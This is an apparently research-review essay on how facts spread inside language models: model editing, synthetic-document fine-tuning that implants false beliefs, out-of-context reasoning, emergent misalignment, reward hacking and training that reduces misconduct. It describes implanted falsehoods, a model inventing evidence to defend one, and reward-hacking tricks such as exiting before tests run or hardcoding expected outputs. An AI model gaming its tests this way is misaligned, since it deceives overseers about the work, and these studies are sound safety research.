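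One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. When asked afterward what language he speaks, models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for the edited fact was much closer to the gradient for the wrong answer than to the gradient for the correct one. Edits in one language often failed to carry over to another, and gradient similarity across languages was near zero.

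Negation produced the opposite failure. After the same edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues' abstract associates such failures with very low gradient similarity, but they measured very high similarity for negation. Raising the probability of "Syria" in the edited sentence also raised it in the negated one, where it should have fallen. Gradient similarity predicts whether an edit will affect a second fact, but the correct change may be in the opposite direction or toward a different answer.

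Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, found the same problem in newer models. For a small update to lower a model's score for a negated statement as much as it raises the score for the original, the two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The cosine was about 0.85 in two Qwen3 models and Olmo 3 7B.

Chang and colleagues also prove a theorem about what small updates could achieve in principle. Let $\phi_p$ be the gradient of a model's score for a statement $p$. They require the logic to hold for every possible small change to the weights, including badly chosen ones. For negation, this means $\phi_{\neg p} = -\phi_p$. For a fact and its converse, such as "A is B's parent" and "B is A's child", the gradients must be equal. A model could satisfy both conditions if its gradients kept information about the entities separate from information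 about the relation.

The trouble starts with composition. If Prince has exactly one sibling, then "Prince's sibling is a lawyer" amounts to "this person is Prince's sibling and this person is a lawyer", so a model that handles composition must handle "and". Chang and colleagues assume that whenever some combination of gradients adds up to zero, it still does after each statement has been joined to a further statement $q$ by "and". It follows that a function $F$, linear in each of its two inputs, gives the gradient of any conjunction:

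$$\phi_{p \wedge q} = F(\phi_p, \phi_q).$$

Write $u$ for $\phi_p$. Since "$p$ and $p$" means the same as $p$, $F(u,u) = u$. The same reasoning for "not $p$", whose gradient is $-u$, gives $F(-u,-u) = -u$. But because $F$ is linear in each input, the two minus signs cancel:

$$F(-u,-u) = (-1)(-1)\,F(u,u) = u.$$

So $u = -u$, which means $u = 0$. All the gradients vanish, so no small update has a first-order effect on any fact.

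The algebra is correct, but the assumption about "and" is very strong. Because $\phi_p + \phi_{\neg p} = 0$, the assumption requires that $\phi_{p\wedge q} + \phi_{\neg p\wedge q} = 0$. Let $p$ be "it is Tuesday" and $q$ be "it is raining". Hearing rain on the roof should make both "it is Tuesday and raining" and "it is not Tuesday and it is raining" more probable. A perfectly coherent reasoner would therefore violate the assumption, which lets one go up only if the other goes down by the same amount.

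The theorem therefore rules out one simple way for changes to spread through a model, but it doesn't show that a system that learns in small steps must end up incoherent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fails their conditions might still propagate changes through well-chosen updates, or through larger ones that alter the gradients along the way. The measured cosine of 0.85 is stronger evidence about present models than the proof is, though it may be high partly because a statement and its negation end in the same word.

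### Edits that do carry over

Small models can propagate an edit if their training gave them the right structure. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* describes 12-layer models trained only on text describing 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The text included every relation for half the families, but for the rest it left out everyone's father and mother while still naming the sons and daughters.

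All the models memorized their training text, but they differed in whether they could fill in the missing parents. Every model did badly at this when trained with little weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. Some became almost perfect with more weight decay, while others still failed.

The researchers looked for the difference in the vectors that the models used for people. They fitted a matrix $M_r$ to each relation $r$, so that the number $s^\top M_r\, o$ would be close to 1 if person $o$ stands in that relation to person $s$ and close to 0 if not. Such a representation is called bilinear, and it makes inference easy because

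$$s^\top M_r\, o = o^\top M_r^\top s.$$

Transposing the matrix for "husband" gives a matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gives one for "father". In a model that could infer the missing parents, the fitted matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the best layers, compared with one in three by chance. They also passed the transposition and multiplication tests. In a model that couldn't infer the missing parents, the matrices did little better than chance.

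The researchers made 50 edits to each model, each time fine-tuning a single layer to change who a woman's husband was. Models with and without bilinear structure both learned the new husband almost perfectly. Those with it usually also named the woman as the new man's wife and him as her children's father, while the others almost never did. Across models, the strength of the bilinear structure accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits spread to related facts.

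The same editing operation, on networks of the same design, can succeed or fail depending on how the network has organized what it knows. This is evidence that the editing tool isn't always at fault when an edit fails to change related facts. It also means that a transformer can have something close to the property that premise 3 of the integrated-agent argument describes, at least for eight family relations in a world that contains only those relations. The researchers don't know whether large pretrained models have such structure, and doubt that any single structure covers everything those models know.

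### What ought to follow from an edit

Outside that small world, a woman's new husband does not become the father of her children, but the test counts that inference as correct because in the invented families a mother's husband is always her children's father. RippleEdits has a similar problem. In the worked example, Prince's mother should stay the same when he gains a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. But one of the rules Cohen and colleagues describe for generating test questions gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's as well.

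Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that it is often unclear what else a model should believe after a fact is edited. A model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else. Philosophers have tried to settle such questions by asking which possible world where the edited fact holds is most similar to the actual one, but often no single world is clearly the most similar. The consequences of more drastic edits are even harder to work out. Nobody can list what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese, or say whether the Apollo astronauts would then have brought back cheese and lied about it.

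An edit also lacks the context a person would use to interpret it. Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who says so, and whether the tower has moved or the speaker is joking. The editing algorithm receives only a prompt and a required answer. The conclusions a model should draw from an edit also depend on its other beliefs. Researchers seldom check these, so an answer that seems odd after an edit may be reasonable given those beliefs.

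These points make any single score on a test like RippleEdits weaker evidence, particularly for the false facts, but they don't account for all the failures. If Nicholas is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas's sibling, whatever else is true. Hase and colleagues also tested editing in a setting where the correct answers are known exactly. They trained a transformer from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata facts and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model supplied the correct probability for every related fact. The edited transformer's probabilities consistently differed from these, so its failures can't all be due to unclear questions.

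### Surgery and ordinary learning

A defender of the integrated-agent argument could reply that an edited model never learned the new fact. It has read many sentences that put the Space Needle in Seattle, and the edit only overrides one layer's output for one key. In a related point, Hase and colleagues ask why fine-tuning on a few prompts and answers should trigger whatever belief-revision process a model has acquired. Premise 3 is about facts that a system knows, and an answer forced by an edit may not count as knowledge.

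The reply is fair to ROME but doesn't resolve the problem. Edited models can usually give the new fact when the subject is named by an alias, so they do more than repeat one sentence. The gradient argument applies to every small step of ordinary training as well as to direct edits of a model's weights. Balesni and colleagues' models learned invented facts through ordinary fine-tuning, with no older facts to contradict, and still couldn't combine two of them without writing out the steps.

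Ordinary training has a great advantage over editing because the text usually includes a real fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. After Messi's move, newspapers reported his new league and home as well as his new team, so a model trained on those reports could learn each fact separately. Its answers would agree with one another even if learning one fact had no effect on what it believed about the others. An edit changes one fact without supplying text about its consequences. Failed edits are therefore poor evidence about how consistent a model will be on familiar subjects, and somewhat better evidence that its consistency there comes from the text it has read. Testing whether a new fact spreads further when a model learns it in the usual way, from many documents that take it for granted, requires a different kind of experiment.

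## False facts implanted by training on synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers make up a fact, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and fine-tune another model on them. Safety researchers use the method to study situations they can't easily stage, such as a model mistaking a test for real use, and to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless falsehoods. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely facts implanted this way resemble ordinary knowledge. One of its 24 false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

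### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons to accept the claim and some of its consequences. Hase and colleagues had objected that a bare edit leaves open what else should change. The description specifies some of those changes. If the claim were that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the description could specify whether a year would still be as long.

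A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises each one once. This produces about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens for one fact. Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the whole collection. They put a short marker before each synthetic document, which the model read but did not learn to produce.

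A well-integrated fact should come up when it is relevant and not otherwise, but without the web pages and the marker, models brought up their new fact too readily. After training on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention the drug in a scene for a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The two precautions reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

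For comparison, the researchers tried two other ways to implant the same facts. They had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before the conversation starts), each as convincing as possible, and used the best one. They also split each imagined world into single-sentence claims and edited these into the model with AlphaEdit.

The facts came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of facts | Example | What it contradicts |
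|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

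The cake fact is in the egregious group, partly because it comes with other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Plausibility, measured by the probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answer in two-option questions, accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

### Using the fact

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted claim resembles ordinary knowledge in how the model uses it, how well it holds up when challenged and how the model represents it internally. This definition lets them compare methods without first deciding whether a language model can really believe anything.

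The researchers used three types of question to test whether the model applied the false fact. Downstream tasks are practical tasks that require the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. Causal questions ask about a consequence of the fact without mentioning it, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. Fermi estimates are rough calculations built from plausible guesses, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers too ambiguous to judge.

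The fine-tuned models and the prompted ones used most of the implanted facts in all three types of question, although they did worse on egregious facts in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. One fine-tuned model had learned that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, it built this supposed effect into the code, and when asked to estimate the tuition income of certain graduate programs, it listed the effect among the reasons for student demand. The facts also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, even though the training documents were all in English. Direct edits had often failed to carry over to other languages in Qin and colleagues' tests.

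These results show much better integration than the edits in RippleEdits. They don't contradict the failures on two-hop questions, because these models could write that ovens run at 450°F before working out the cost of repairs. The models also recalled the right fact even though no question named it, which is the new result.

The documents may also have contained some of the inferences. The imagined world includes consequences of the claim, so some of the 40,000 documents about cakes may well discuss bakery safety or worn-out ovens. A model trained on those documents could answer the test questions without inferring anything from the temperature.

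### Resistance to challenge

To test how firmly the models held the false facts, Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The warning barely affected the fine-tuned models, but prompted models often went back to the truth. When asked about the Kansas vote, for example, the prompted model replied that voters had rejected the amendment, while the fine-tuned model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

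In another test, Claude argued against the implanted fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave in, but fine-tuned models mostly kept to their facts and often argued back with details from the imagined world. The fine-tuned models kept to egregious facts less consistently. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of both the true and the false world and asked which was more likely, neither fine-tuning nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious facts.

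A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the false fact. To check for this, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. It abandoned subtle and before-cutoff false facts much more often than the fine-tuned models did, which is good evidence that fine-tuning did more than teach the models to pretend.

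Longer reasoning also had almost no effect on one model's answers about implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and had it look for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F. The researchers suggest that reasoning training gives models little incentive to question their firm beliefs. Current models can reason for much longer than 1,200 tokens, so the result may not hold for them.

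When a simulated search tool returned a description of the true world, the models' belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. But unmodified models shown a description of the false world shifted about as far toward the false facts, so the drop probably came more from general trust in search results than from lingering doubt about the implanted facts.

### The inverse-cube model

Newton's law of gravity and the implanted version are

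$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^3}.$$

When the distance between two bodies doubles, the gravitational force between them falls to a quarter, but under the false inverse cube law it would fall to an eighth. The model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems and also changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text that asserted the inverse cube law, it identified the law as false.

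A request to find errors hints that there is one, but the hint alone can't explain the result. The Kansas model received the same kind of request, quibbled about a six-week abortion ban, and again concluded that the amendment had passed. The second model must have kept some knowledge of the real law of gravity to pick out the false one. Fine-tuning had apparently added a new answer without erasing the old one, and the form of the task determined which one the model gave.

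This is one fact out of 24, but it fits a wider pattern. Asking models to critique an answer based on their implanted fact greatly reduced belief in the egregious facts and had less effect on the others. In some cases, saying that a different model had written the answer reduced belief more, although who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is true.

The example counts against premise 3 whether or not the model believed the inverse cube law. If it did, that belief had no effect on its critique. If it had only learned to write as if it believed the law, as a defender of the integrated-agent argument might say, then it knew the real law and didn't use it in physics problems, which is a failure of the action test. In both cases, the model could produce something in one setting but didn't use it in another where it was obviously relevant. The example is in one respect a clearer counterexample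 than the reversal curse, because the model could retrieve both laws and needed only to notice that they conflict.

The conflict was artificial, however. Ordinary training text also contains contradictions, but it seldom includes 20 million tokens that contradict a basic law of physics the model has already learned.

### Looking for the fact inside the network

Researchers can sometimes tell from a network's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. A linear probe takes the activity as a vector $h$ and computes

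$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the number $b$ so that it separates statements known to be true from statements known to be false. Slocum and colleagues fitted one on 200 simple statements about which category a thing belongs to, such as whether the subject of a passage is a company or a plant. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe then classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. For cakes, that means accepting 450°F and rejecting 350°F.

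Both fine-tuned and prompted models did well on this test except with the most egregious false facts. The prompted models did well even though they often abandoned the same claims when challenged, which is a reason to be cautious about the probe.

In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction in the network's activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, using the same kind of synthetic documents for both, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Because the true facts came from synthetic documents too, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts the model had learned from such documents. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the after-cutoff facts and three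 of the five before-cutoff ones.

A probe's ability to pick out an implanted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One probe responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios, but also to signs that something was normal or unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected their style. It is harder to explain away the probes' failure to pick out other implanted facts, which no detector of this kind could distinguish from ordinary knowledge after training.

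### Why varied documents work

The most informative experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did roughly as well on direct questions about the fact as models trained on many kinds of document that used it, but much worse on downstream tasks, causal questions and Fermi estimates.

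Documents also worked better when they agreed with the imagined world and supported the claim directly. Making them more realistic helped much less than making them consistent, and it made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, although a careful reader would care about both realism and sources.

In one version, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in egregious false facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the rest, even though the model easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy when the researchers asked about them.

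This is less strange in light of the training objective. Training raises the probability of "450°F" in a sentence about cakes, whatever the model could infer about the sentence's truth. With a warning $d$ at the top, a training step raises

$$\log p_\theta(\text{450°F} \mid d, \text{sentence so far}),$$

and the same change in the weights will usually also raise the probability without $d$, unless the network processes the two cases differently. Training on conversations that told the model to pretend the claim was true did prevent the belief from taking hold. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the changes then affected only the part of the network that handles role-play.

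Ordinary knowledge may become integrated in a similar way. A model encounters oven temperatures in recipes, appliance manuals, chemistry lessons and complaints about burnt cakes, and has to use the fact differently in each. Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate a fact into its existing knowledge, which would explain why training in English carried over to Korean. Alternatively, each type of document may teach the model a separate use of the fact, much as Zhang and colleagues' model had to be trained on a fact as the second step of an inference before it could use it there. The inverse-cube model fits the second explanation better, since its documents evidently taught it to calculate with the law but not to defend it in a critique. Researchers could test the two explanations by leaving one consequence of a claim out of every document and checking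 whether the model infers it.

Models vary in how easily they take up false facts, but larger models don't seem to be more resistant. Across several families with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as much as smaller ones, and the effect was especially strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These models are now well behind the best available, and Slocum and colleagues say the method's effect on more capable systems remains uncertain.

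### A model trained to believe its prompt

Putting a fact in a prompt takes much less work than writing 40,000 documents, and prompts sometimes have surprisingly lasting effects. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and then found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. But when they gave Gemini a role in an obviously staged scenario, it nearly always dropped the role once they told it to stop role-playing. They suggest that a plausible prompt may change what a model believes, while an implausible one only leads it to play a role.

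Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They generated about ten thousand false facts and a set of documents for each. A training example put one fact in the tag, followed by a document that took the fact for granted, and the model learned to predict only the document. The training also included some true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary questions unrelated to the tagged fact.

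Sutradhar and Roger then tested the model on facts it had never seen. For example, they might use a tag that made New York City the capital of Canada and put it in the Himalayas, then ask roughly how many meters above sea level Canada's capital is. Their belief rate is the share of answers that use the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

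Most of the increase came from the first hundred facts, and each further tenfold increase in the number of facts added only about 0.1. The model therefore seems to have learned a general way of treating whatever is in the tag. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which made the task easier. On claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

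The tagged facts held up less well under challenge than facts implanted one at a time by fine-tuning. After two rebuttals, the model still asserted a tagged fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. In one example, a version based on OLMo 2 7B had a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When told that Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model made up a 2006 rebranding of the Cupertino office to explain the confusion. The false fact spread to related beliefs here, but the model kept them consistent by inventing evidence.

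In a second stage of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for treating the tagged fact as true and never mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. This raised the share of conversations in which the model held on to the fact to 55%. But it also trained the model directly on their measure of belief, and they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more.

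They also ran a check that didn't depend on the model's answers, using a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into the words it points toward. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken" just after the model had read the tag. The original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. After the first stage of training, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens no longer showed a difference. But training had also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become worse at flagging falsehoods in general. The lens also didn't predict which tagged facts the model would defend before the reward training.

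Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, gave less encouraging results. It acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases. Most of its apparent belief was just following the tag. A more capable model may be better at separating information in the prompt from its own knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that implanting one false fact made models more inclined to treat other nonexistent things as real. They asked the models whether made-up things were real, including a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. The original Qwen3-8B gave these an average probability of 0.8% of being real. Across 25 models that they had fine-tuned, each on documents about a single false fact, the average was 34.3%, and in the model trained to believe its tag it was 11.6%. Confidence in real things hardly changed.

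## How far the effects of fine-tuning spread to other behavior

Training a model on one false fact can make it more likely to treat a river as real, even though the training documents never mentioned that river. This is hard to explain if training only stores separate facts. In other experiments, the effects of fine-tuning have spread much further.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning is using facts learned in training to reach a conclusion when those facts are not in the context. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested a demanding version, in which no single training document contained the conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and five others identified only by number. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least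 2,000 km from the numbered city, so the model couldn't just name a nearby one, and the researchers added random error so it couldn't match the distances to ones it had memorized.

Models were fine-tuned on distances involving cities identified only by number, such as City 50337 for Paris. After about 5,000 examples for each city, they could identify the cities and answer questions about their countries and typical foods much better than chance, without written reasoning or any of the distances in the prompt.

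The training objective suggests how this could happen. One distance confines a place to a circle on the globe, a second usually leaves two points, and a third picks one of them. For known cities $c_i$ at distances $d_i$, fine-tuning lowers

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(d_i \mid \text{City 50337}, c_i).$$

A model could memorize each distance separately, but representing City 50337 much like Paris would improve its predictions of all the distances at once. The model could then use facts about Paris from its earlier training to answer a question about the city's food. Similarly, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine an invented fact with a familiar one about the programming language Scala. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine the network's internal representations to confirm it.

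In another task, models were trained only on pairs such as $x = 19$ and $f(x) = 6$. They could often state the rule (divide by 3 and round down) and could also compute inverses. The inverses are striking given the reversal curse, because a model that had only memorized the pairs would have to recall them backward. Learning the rule lets a model work out the inverse instead.

GPT-3.5 did worse when it had the examples in its prompt and had to answer without written reasoning than when it was fine-tuned on them. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the models worked out the hidden facts during training, since they seem unable to do so by recalling many examples when answering. Fine-tuning had the advantage of thousands of examples, compared with at most 200 in the prompt, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. Even after fine-tuning, the results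 were unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both.

### From insecure code to unrelated subjects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws also gave harmful or deceptive answers on topics unrelated to programming. They named this "emergent misalignment", where a misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists later work that found the effect in other model families and with other training data, including data about aesthetic preferences.

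The usual hypothesis is that the model generalizes from the malicious intent behind the examples. Suppose that each example is $r$ times as likely to come from a malicious author as from a well-meaning one. An ideal statistician who saw $n$ independent examples would multiply the odds of malice by

$$r^n.$$

With $r = 1.1$ and $n = 100$, the odds rise nearly 14,000-fold. If a network does something similar, a shift toward malice would make all the insecure code more probable at once, just as the resemblance to Paris improves the predictions of all the distances. The same shift would also affect answers on other subjects. Researchers have found internal features of a misaligned "persona" that control the effect, which gives this explanation some direct support.

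Fine-tuning can also affect other behavior in ways the researcher did not predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name favorite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with just under 100 examples each. He predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal, but their political answers changed in much the same way. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 out of 9, while both new models often gave 0. Both also became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

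Because the two regions had nearly the same effect, the cause is probably something the datasets share. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, or may just have become less coherent. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

These results show that fine-tuning a language model in one area can affect its behavior in unrelated areas. But premise 3 of the integrated-agent argument is about facts affecting the beliefs and motives they are relevant to, and liking Clemson football is not relevant to abortion.

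### A belief that did not protect against later training

Jose and Stastny's experiment on reward hacking may come closest to testing premise 3's claim about motives. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models can learn to do this in reinforcement learning, where they attempt tasks and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, much like models trained on insecure code.

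One simple remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers say in the prompt during reinforcement learning that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack but mostly doesn't become misaligned in other ways, presumably because hacking with permission is not a sign of bad character. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief learned beforehand could have the same effect as the prompt. If a model already believed that reward hacking is acceptable, learning to do it shouldn't make the rest of its behavior worse.

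They used synthetic document fine-tuning to give Llama 3.3 70B this belief. The roughly 56,000 documents totaled about 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used for one fact. The documents presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. One was a fictional magazine essay from 2035 about how the industry had learned to value systems that find loopholes.

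The implant seemed to work on tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief depth. The model endorsed the idea when asked directly, relied on it in related tasks, and held to it when challenged much more often than the original model did. It also judged actual hacks from the reinforcement learning runs more favorably, whether the researchers presented them as its own work or another model's.

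The reinforcement learning used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. A model could pass these tests by ending the program before they ran, or by writing code that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. The prompt described both tricks. As a control, the researchers trained models on a repaired version that allowed neither trick. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of harmful or deceptive behavior in simulated situations and averaged the scores.

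All the models that learned to hack ended up doing so nearly 100% of the time. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without the documents and from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with them, so the documents made matters worse, although they were meant to protect. Of the 126 ways to split the nine runs into groups of five and four, the actual split gave the most extreme difference, so the paper reports a probability of $1/126 \approx 0.008$ that chance alone would produce it.

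Part of this difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents had raised the score on one of the ten measures from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny don't know why the documents had this effect. Leaving out that measure gives a fairer picture of the effect of learning to hack.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
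| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large with the documents. On the repaired problems, the document-trained model rose only to 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to hack rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

A short statement in the training prompt limited how far the effects of learning to hack spread to other behavior, which training on 200 million tokens had failed to do. One version of the statement asked the model to exploit the tests because this would help the developers, and described doing so as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Original Llama models trained with such prompts learned to hack but scored about the same as models that had never learned to. The prompts also helped the document-trained model, though one of the two versions worked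 unreliably on it. The method may not work on all models, since another group reported no measurable benefit on those it tested.

The document-trained model also learned to hack sooner, which might seem to explain its higher scores. But the training method compares several attempts at the same problem. It strengthens attempt $i$ in proportion to

$$r_i - \bar r,$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar r$ is the average for the group. Once every attempt succeeds by hacking, the rewards are equal, the difference is 0 and the model stops changing. A model that learns early therefore doesn't go on accumulating practice, and in the runs with documents misalignment stayed flat after that point.

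A better objection is that the admirable systems in the 2035 essay find loopholes and report them to their developers, while the models in the experiment just used them. A model could accept everything in the essay and consistently regard silent hacking as bad. Jose and Stastny allow that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. However, the trained model did judge those hacks more favorably, so its new opinion covered them but didn't prevent the hacking from making the model worse in other ways.

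### Adding an association and overriding one

Synthetic documents can influence what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. One was a museum label describing an imaginary study in which the two occurred together across 137 AI models. The original Llama did not give noticeably more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after learning to hack, so it had no strong link between the two beforehand.

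Training on the documents alone didn't produce such answers either. The rate rose substantially only in models that were trained on the documents and then learned to hack. These models in effect combined something they had learned about reward hackers in general with a habit they acquired later. *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reports a similar result, in which two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about their intended character.

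Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, training on documents can add a new association but can't override an established one. Pretraining had presumably linked reward hacking to bad conduct through far more text than the 200 million tokens in their documents. Training on the documents changed what the model said about hacking but didn't remove that link.

The gradient argument about edited facts shows how this is possible. If the gradients for hacking and for misaligned conduct point in broadly the same direction, learning to hack will also make misaligned conduct more likely. To protect the model, the documents would have had to make those gradients less similar. Training the model to write that hacking is acceptable doesn't necessarily do this, and asking for its opinion of hacking doesn't measure the gradients. Nobody has reported measuring them in this experiment.

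It is even less clear why the documents increased the misalignment. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were supposed to weaken. Text that denies a connection still mentions both things together, and Chang and colleagues found that training a model on a statement tends to raise the probability of its negation too. This could explain the increase, but it is a guess.

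Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the distinction between adding and overriding is only a first approximation. Their main documents also tried to add a link, between hacking and helpfulness. The two sets of documents differed in subject, length, and whether they opposed an existing belief, and the experiments used one model and one set of programming problems. A cleaner test would vary only the strength of the existing association. Using more documents, or training all the model's weights instead of a small added set, might also override associations that these documents could not.

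### Ethical advice and the model's own conduct

Anthropic has had more success in spreading good behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of conversation and measured how often it misbehaved. Their tests put the model in a fictional job where it could achieve its goal through serious misconduct.

| Fine-tuning data | Approximate size | Misconduct rate |
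|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with fuller ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison. The model always refused to misbehave in both datasets, but the third dataset included more explanation of why. Examples of good behavior alone had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests.

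The conversations in the last row are less like the tests, because the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this advice reduced the model's own misconduct by as much as training on 28 times more data from situations like the tests did. The subject of the conversations was not enough by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how its models should behave and why, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Rewriting may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons as well as the one between the second and third rows.

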